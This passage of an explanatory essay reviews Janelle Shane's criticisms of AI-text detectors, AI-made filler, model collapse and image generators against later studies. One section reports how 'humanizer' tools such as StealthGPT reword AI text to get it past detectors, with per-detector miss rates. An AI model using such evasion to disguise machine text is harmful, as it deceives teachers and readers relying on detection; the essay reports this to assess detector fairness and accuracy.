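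| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False-positive rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 27 | 48.5 | 64% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 27 | 4.9 | 15% |

Both assumptions about cheating are realistic. In surveys by HEPI, a British higher education think tank, the share of undergraduates who put AI-generated text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026, according to HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*. (Not all of a student's essays need be affected, so the share of essays may be lower.)

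Shane's claim that a single false positive makes a detector useless is therefore too strong. With an error rate of 0.5%, a website could estimate how many of its product reviews are machine-written, and a teacher could decide which students to talk to. But Shane was thinking of punishment, for which a low rate is less reassuring. If errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 essays during a degree has an 18% chance of at least one false flag at 0.5% per essay. They probably aren't independent, because a detector that misreads a student's style once is likely to do it again. In that case, fewer students would be falsely flagged, but those students would be flagged several times. Shane had warned that disadvantaged students would be "repeatedly singled out". A page from the CUNY Graduate Center cites an estimate that even a 1% rate, applied to 22.35 million first-year college essays,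 would produce 223,500 false flags in a year.

Teachers who don't use detection software may still suspect that a text was written by AI, and their guesses can be less accurate than the software's. In Cheng, Lin and colleagues' *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* (2025), human raters judged 30 texts written entirely by people. They attributed 13 to AI and called another 12 a mixture of human and AI writing. The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to trust a reader's instinct over a good detector.

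### Better detectors

Some detectors now have error rates near the lower figure in the table. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, tested three commercial detectors and the old GPT-2 detector. Their human texts were 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels and résumés. Four models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, wrote a counterpart to each passage. Jabarian and Imas also ran the machine-written texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewords AI text to get it past detectors. The ranges cover different genres and, for missed texts, different models:

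| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | AI texts missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.75% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| GPT-2 detector | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 15–95% |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off score for each detector and genre using the same texts. But with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, Pangram still flagged none of the human passages and missed only 1% to 3% of the AI ones. Jabarian and Imas also considered an institution that allows a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%. Pangram could meet that limit while missing less than 1% of AI texts. Originality.ai missed up to 23%, and GPTZero could meet the limit only by flagging nothing.

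On these figures, the GPT-2 detector's result for Shane's book was ordinary for that tool. Even with a cut-off of 0.9, it flagged about 90% of the human-written passages. This is hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' study, where no detector flagged more than 12% of the American essays, according to Shane's reading of the chart. The studies used different kinds of text, and the two groups may also have run the tool differently.

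Epoch AI, a research group, came closer to repeating Shane's test. It took 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, nearly all certain to predate ChatGPT, and ran them through the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. A detector that flags none of 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of around 0.5%, but this result is far from what Shane saw.

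Detection methods have changed less than their results. Epoch AI describes Pangram as a trained classifier that doesn't use perplexity. Its makers look for human texts that it misclassifies and train it on them. OpenAI could have done the same with the sandwich passage. GPTZero still relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", which is how much surprise varies across a text, and it also flagged nothing. A perplexity-based detector can therefore have few false positives, at least on work by professional writers.

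A detector's error rate also depends on which of its labels a reader counts as detecting AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram labelled very few real college application essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". Both tools also have a "mixed" label. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted that label and accepted low-confidence verdicts.

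### Non-native writers and mixed texts since 2023

Published authors' work is an easy test for AI-text detectors. Jabarian and Imas covered six genres, but student essays were not among them, and they did not compare native and non-native writers. Evidence on whether detectors treat those two groups differently is mixed.

Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three detectors on 72 abstracts of journal articles published by 2021. Half had authors at institutions in English-speaking countries. GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the abstracts, ZeroGPT flagged 17%, and a tool called DetectGPT flagged 32%. There was no consistent bias against non-native authors, since ZeroGPT made more errors on abstracts by native authors and DetectGPT made more on those by non-native authors. The result is weak evidence about students' writing because journal abstracts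 have usually been edited and reviewed.

Pratama found a clearer difference when ChatGPT and Gemini polished the same abstracts for readability. GPTZero then rated 25% of the non-native authors' abstracts (18 of 72) as 100% AI, compared with 11% of the native authors' (8 of 72). People had written all of these abstracts before a chatbot reworded them. In early 2023, polishing by ChatGPT had helped TOEFL essays pass as human. By the end of 2024, polishing risked getting a text flagged as AI, and the risk was greater for non-native authors, who have the most reason to want the help.

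Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reported that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). In an independent test by Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah, *Evaluating the accuracy and reliability of AI content detectors in academic contexts* (2026), the detector Originality.ai did better on professional writers' texts than on essays by students of English as a foreign language, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The bias may not apply to all second-language writing, since *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictable essays than native speakers did.

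Detectors did much worse overall in Hadra and colleagues' study than in Jabarian and Imas's. On 192 texts, Turnitin was right 61% of the time and Originality.ai 69%. One reason is that the detectors had to sort texts into human, AI and hybrid, while Jabarian and Imas had no hybrids. Turnitin recognised 31% of the hybrids and Originality.ai 2%. Many students now write hybrids, drafting some parts themselves and generating or rewording others, and a detector that is nearly perfect on pure texts may be of little help with them. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of Turnitin on 81 essays, which suggested that it overstates light use of AI and understates heavy use.

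Disguising AI text still helps it evade detectors, though less than in 2023. *The Robustness of AI-Classifiers in the Face of AI-Assisted Plagiarism* (Ibrahim, Al Otaibi and Sibai, 2025) reports that Turnitin's accuracy fell slightly on paraphrased AI text and considerably on humanized text. Epoch AI gave three leading models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of these imitations, and about a quarter of the scientific ones.

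Shane's conclusion that the cheat is safer than the honest student no longer holds for the better detectors. Even GPTZero, the commercial tool that StealthGPT fooled most often, flagged at least 23% of the disguised texts in every genre and at most 2.4% of the human ones. Many cheats escape, but they are much more likely to be flagged than honest students.

### Advice to universities

Many teaching centres nevertheless give much the same advice as Shane. The University of Kentucky's CELT does not recommend detectors for assessment, and the university has no licence for one. CELT accepts that some tools usually recognise unmodified AI text, but its objections include student privacy, the suspicion that routine checks create, and people's tendency to treat a machine's number as a fact. It suggests splitting large assignments into stages, giving students class time to work on them, and having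 them talk about how they did the work. *The Case Against AI Detectors*, from Bowdoin's Hastings Initiative, also declines to support the tools, citing both Liang and colleagues and Hadra and colleagues. *AI Detection and Accountability*, a teaching guide from Idaho, ranks Turnitin, Pangram and GPTZero among the most valid detectors but tells teachers that their scores don't prove AI use.

Better error rates don't answer the objection that a detector's score can't be checked. A plagiarism checker points to the source that a student copied, so anyone can compare the two texts, whereas a detector gives only a score, which Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, call an unverifiable estimate. Students accused because of a score have to find their own evidence. One at the University of California, Davis, cleared himself in 2023 with his document's edit history,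 according to Gaviola's *Proving Humanity*. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* reports that in July 2025 the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales published four cases about alleged AI misconduct, and that it had upheld three of the complaints at least in part.

Detector makers mostly advise against testing short texts, and Turnitin suggests a minimum of 300 words. Shane's passage was nearly 500 words long and still scored about 92% fake, and Hadra and colleagues found that both detectors they tested did worse on longer texts. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, Turnitin launched its detector with a stated false-positive rate of 1 in 100 and later said that the rate could be up to four times higher in some cases.

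OpenAI gave up on its detector sooner, withdrawing it within six months of its launch. The classifier, released in January 2023, a month after Shane's first post, was meant to recognise text from many language models. It caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Among the 1,000 essays in the example above, it would have flagged 26 machine-written ones and 81 human-written ones.

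## Mislabelled teaching posters, AI-made filler and hype

On 17 March 2024 Shane published "Shaped like information", a post about a poster for small children. She had asked ChatGPT for a colourful guide to basic geometric shapes, and DALL-E 3 drew a grid of shapes with cheerful faces. Only the circle at the upper left had the right label. DALL-E 3 spelled one other name correctly, "square", but used it to label a second circle. Shane also describes a triangle labelled "hectanbie", a sun with six lobes labelled "hoboz" and an eight-pointed star labelled "flotn".

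Shane then asked ChatGPT for alt text, the description that screen readers read aloud to blind users. ChatGPT listed a circle, square, triangle, rectangle and hexagon, "clearly labeled with their names". Like its captions for the Magic Eye pictures, the description matched the request better than it matched the image.

### Errors that only experts see

A kindergartener can tell that the poster is nonsense, but Shane considers it typical AI-generated information, on a subject where nearly everyone is an expert. Readers would miss similar errors on other subjects.

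This holds only if AI makes errors about as often on subjects that readers don't know. The poster is a poor test of that, because its main fault is lettering, which DALL-E 3 did badly whatever the subject. Shane's other posters from those months include a two-headed cassowary labelled "Kheo" and a one-horned antelope labelled "Danda". A diagram of the heart from the same generator would probably have been just as bad. But ChatGPT spelled all five names correctly in its alt text, so the poster is weak evidence of how often a chatbot's paragraphs are wrong. The theory of Kalai and colleagues is a better guide to that, and it predicts more errors on facts that appear rarely in the training text. Chatbots could therefore be wrong more often about specialist subjects than about shapes.

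Shane also lists material that people were selling: cookbooks that gave "the veggies" as a protein and "orange colored" as a fruit, maths help with basic mistakes, and research papers that opened with a chatbot's "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Most readers could spot these mistakes too, so they mainly show that the sellers hadn't read what they were selling.

The mushroom guides she mentioned to Scientific American fit her argument better. *AI Turns Deadly* reports that AI-generated guides to edible plants, on sale at Amazon, encouraged readers to gather poisonous mushrooms, and that "online sleuths" found dangerous misidentifications. A beginner who needs such a guide doesn't know enough to spot the error. Shane told Scientific American that she had not predicted a market for text like this.

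### How much of the web is AI text

Shane ends her post by remarking that all of this is going into the training data for the next generation of AI. Several groups have since measured how much AI-generated text is on the web. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, ran a detector on websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, and Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. Search Engine Journal also cites an estimate by Graphite, a search marketing firm.

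| Study | Pages counted | Date | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, English | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, English | Early 2026 | 49.9% (mainly AI-written) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages since ChatGPT, English | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, all languages | August 2026 | About 24% |
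| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |

New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole, which still holds many pages from before 2022. But even for all English pages, two studies of the same archive, both using a detector called Open Pangram, put the AI share at 10% and 33%. Bestvater and colleagues report the share that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, added a second detector and corrected for both detectors' errors. Those choices probably account for much of the gap, but they leave the total uncertain by a factor of three. The figure for pages published since ChatGPT is also uncertain because, according to the Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code.

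The share is clearly rising. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. About four-fifths of the increase came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. The share was 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

AI text need not be false, however. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in how common factual errors were as AI text spread. They did find that AI pages were more cheerful than other pages and more similar to one another in meaning (by 33% on their measure). Their 33 monthly samples could have missed a small rise in errors, but not a large one.

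Developers filter the text they collect, so not all of it reaches the models. Some false text still reaches chatbots' answers. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes an invented skin condition, bixonimania, that several popular chatbots offered as an explanation for sore, itchy eyes.

### Model collapse

Shane's remark raises the larger worry that models will get worse as they learn from each other's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A model loses rare content in the early stage, and by the late stage its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

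*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the cause with a die. Suppose that someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match the results. It can never roll a 2 again. (Ten rolls miss at least one of the six faces about 73% of the time.) With text, a word that makes up a share π of the original has a probability of

(1 − π)ⁿ

of being absent from a sample of n words. If a word occurs once in 30,000 words, a model's new text of that length has a 37% chance of leaving it out, even if the model has learned every frequency perfectly. The next model then can't learn the word at all.

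Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28 (higher is worse) when they kept none of the original text, but the damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of it in each round.

The main reply came the same year. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such experiments throw away old data in each round, whereas old web pages mostly stay online. They trained a series of small models on short children's stories. Error rose when each model's output replaced the earlier text, but not when it was simply added to the pile. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from a machine.)

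They also proved the result for a simple linear model. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is n times the first error. If data accumulate, round i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the pile and adds at most 1/i² of the first error. The total then stays below

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times the first error, however many rounds follow.

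*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. There, collapse means doing worse than a model trained on real data alone, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without limit. Both findings can hold, because a model can be permanently somewhat worse without getting worse with each round of training.

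Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research. They concluded that catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, but that the loss of rare content is a real threat. Schaeffer had also worked on the 2024 reply, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

Developers now add synthetic text on purpose, and its effect depends on the kind. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, a mix of one-third reworded web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web pages alone. The study's closest match to Shane's teaching material was textbook-style chapters that a model made up from keywords. Used alone, these chapters did notably worse than web text. In a mix, they helped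 at one-third of the total but not at two-thirds. The study covered a single round of training, so it can't show what happens over many rounds.

Rare content is still the weak point in the newest work. In one experiment in Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, a very simple language model learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then from its own output for twelve generations. By the end it was writing "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept", much like one of Shane's early networks. This is how many of the rare words survived in the training text:

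| Training text in each generation | Rare words left |
|---|---|
| Model's output only | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% |
| Output only, filtered for plausibility | 2% |

The last row uses a filter that kept the samples to which a separate reference model assigned the highest probability. Selecting text that sounds right in this way made the loss far worse. Le also points out that the remedies assume a supply of fresh human writing, and that people who ask a chatbot instead of finding something out themselves no longer add to that supply.

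Google's falling hallucination rates show that models have so far improved while AI text has spread. Shane is right about where much of that text may end up, but that doesn't mean the next models will be worse overall. The facts most at risk are those that few pages mention, such as the names of paint colours on a small blog.

### Revisions that made pictures worse

In "An exercise in frustration", also from 2024, Shane complained about trying to get an AI-generated picture changed. The post starts from an anonymous Facebook story about an art director who had hired people to make images with AI. When the director asked for small changes, such as removing a person from a shot, the people hired came back with completely different pictures or odd new faults.

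Shane found the story believable because she had just tried to get a picture of a tyrannosaurus inside a closed box. The first box was nearly right, apart from a row of unidentifiable symbols. ChatGPT let users erase part of an image and describe what should go there, so she asked for a tyrannosaurus silhouette and the word "DANGER". The dinosaur had a skinny neck and faced away from the word. She asked for a heavier head and for the dinosaur to turn round, but it gained a huge toothless jaw and still faced away. After two more revisions, it was a blob behind the lettering. She then asked for the same box, only larger. The result shown on AI Weirdness is a different crate with a much better dinosaur and the label "Tyrannosauris".

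A picture of a giraffe on *The Great British Bake Off* also got worse with revision. Shane asked for one deep cherry pie with an intricate lattice, but the fifth revision had four flat pies, a worse lattice and a human hand on the giraffe. When she asked ChatGPT to keep the picture exactly as it was but add heavy rain outside, it drew a new scene on a clear, starry night.

She concluded that every revision either starts over or makes the picture worse, and that anyone who wants more than cheap filler needs a real artist. Her examples are few, and she chose them, but one likely cause would affect other pictures too. DALL-E 3 worked from written descriptions, so it received a comment about a jaw as a new description and had no earlier drawing to correct.

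That cause has largely gone from OpenAI's products, now that one model can handle both the conversation and the picture. ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has better lettering and can check its own output. Shane's 2024 verdict therefore describes an older design, though a fifth revision still might not be better than the first. Better lettering also makes it harder for a parent to notice that nobody checked a poster, because a pentagon may be labelled with a correctly spelled "hexagon" instead of a nonsense word like "Hectanbie".

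Shane also objects that image generators compete with the artists whose work they were trained on without permission or payment, and that training and running the models does a lot of environmental harm. Both objections would apply even to a generator that handled every revision perfectly. She gives no figures for either.

### Fluent text and undeserved trust

Shane gave her fullest account of AI hype in the interview with Scientific American, printed in a 2025 special edition as "Has Generative AI Lost Its Strange Charm?". She said people have always read deeper meaning into generated text, as they might into a leaf blowing across the sidewalk. Now that the text is coherent and often presented as if it had been looked up, people trust it even to tell them whether something is poisonous to dogs.

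Her best example is a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023. Image-labelling programs described its coat as spotted anyway. The same caption would have been correct for any other giraffe, and nobody would have noticed that it wasn't based on the coat in the picture. This supports her idea of hidden errors better than the shapes poster does, because the fault is in the method and doesn't show in ordinary cases.

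She applies similar reasoning to claims that chatbots are conscious. In 2022 an engineer at Google became convinced that its language model LaMDA was sentient, partly because of how it described its own experience. Shane responded with "Interview with a squirrel", an experiment in which GPT-3 fluently described life as a squirrel. If a model can produce such a description whether or not it is true, the description is no evidence either way. This defeats the engineer's argument, but it does not show that no model is sentient. Other kinds of evidence, such as how a model works inside, would have to be considered separately.

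Shane told the magazine that generative AI is not suited to anything "where having the correct answer would be important". She approves of voicemail transcription, where a listener gets the gist and can play the recording if the text is garbled. She also praises drug discovery, in which researchers use more specialised AI to propose combinations of drugs and then test them in a laboratory. She thought the value lay in small applications like these, and that they might succeed in the long term.

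Her own example of drug discovery fits the rule poorly, since a correct answer matters a great deal there. Mathematics fits it even less well, because one false step makes a proof worthless. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Shane's rule would have advised against using AI for this work.

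It worked because a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects any that only sounds right. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what Fermat meant, but they don't have to trust the agents. Laboratory tests serve the same purpose for drugs, but they are slower and more expensive. Shane also advised checking AI captions for slides. A weaker version of her rule would still hold: generative AI is a bad choice where the answer matters and nobody can check it before relying on it, as with the mushroom guides.

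Her expectation that success would come from small applications looks weaker. Bestvater and colleagues report that around half of American adults now use chatbots, and 24% of all adults use them daily. General-purpose chatbots have clearly not given way to specialised tools, though wide use doesn't show that their answers are good.

### Back to the laptop

Shane's interest has moved away from the leading models. In January 2025 she wrote that she is generally "uninterested in generative AI that's too close to the real thing". She wrote the post about an exception, an AI imitation of the building game Minecraft in which a cave could turn into a smooth shadow within three frames. She called it "so glitchy and broken that it's strangely compelling".

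Every October since 2019, she has also published a list of AI-generated drawing prompts. For AI Weirdness' *Botober 2025* (2025), she used char-rnn, a tiny network from 2015 that builds text letter by letter, instead of the most capable models. She trained it on about 800 vintage jello recipes, and it produced a recipe for One Banana Salad that contained no bananas. The directions called for chopped water, as did the recipes that first got her started.

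In 2026 Shane first tried Google's Gemma 3, a much larger model than char-rnn, but gave up when it suggested "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list. She went back to char-rnn and trained it on 42,000 names of registered racehorses. The network runs on her laptop and learns only from the text she gives it, with no training on internet text (AI Weirdness, 2026).
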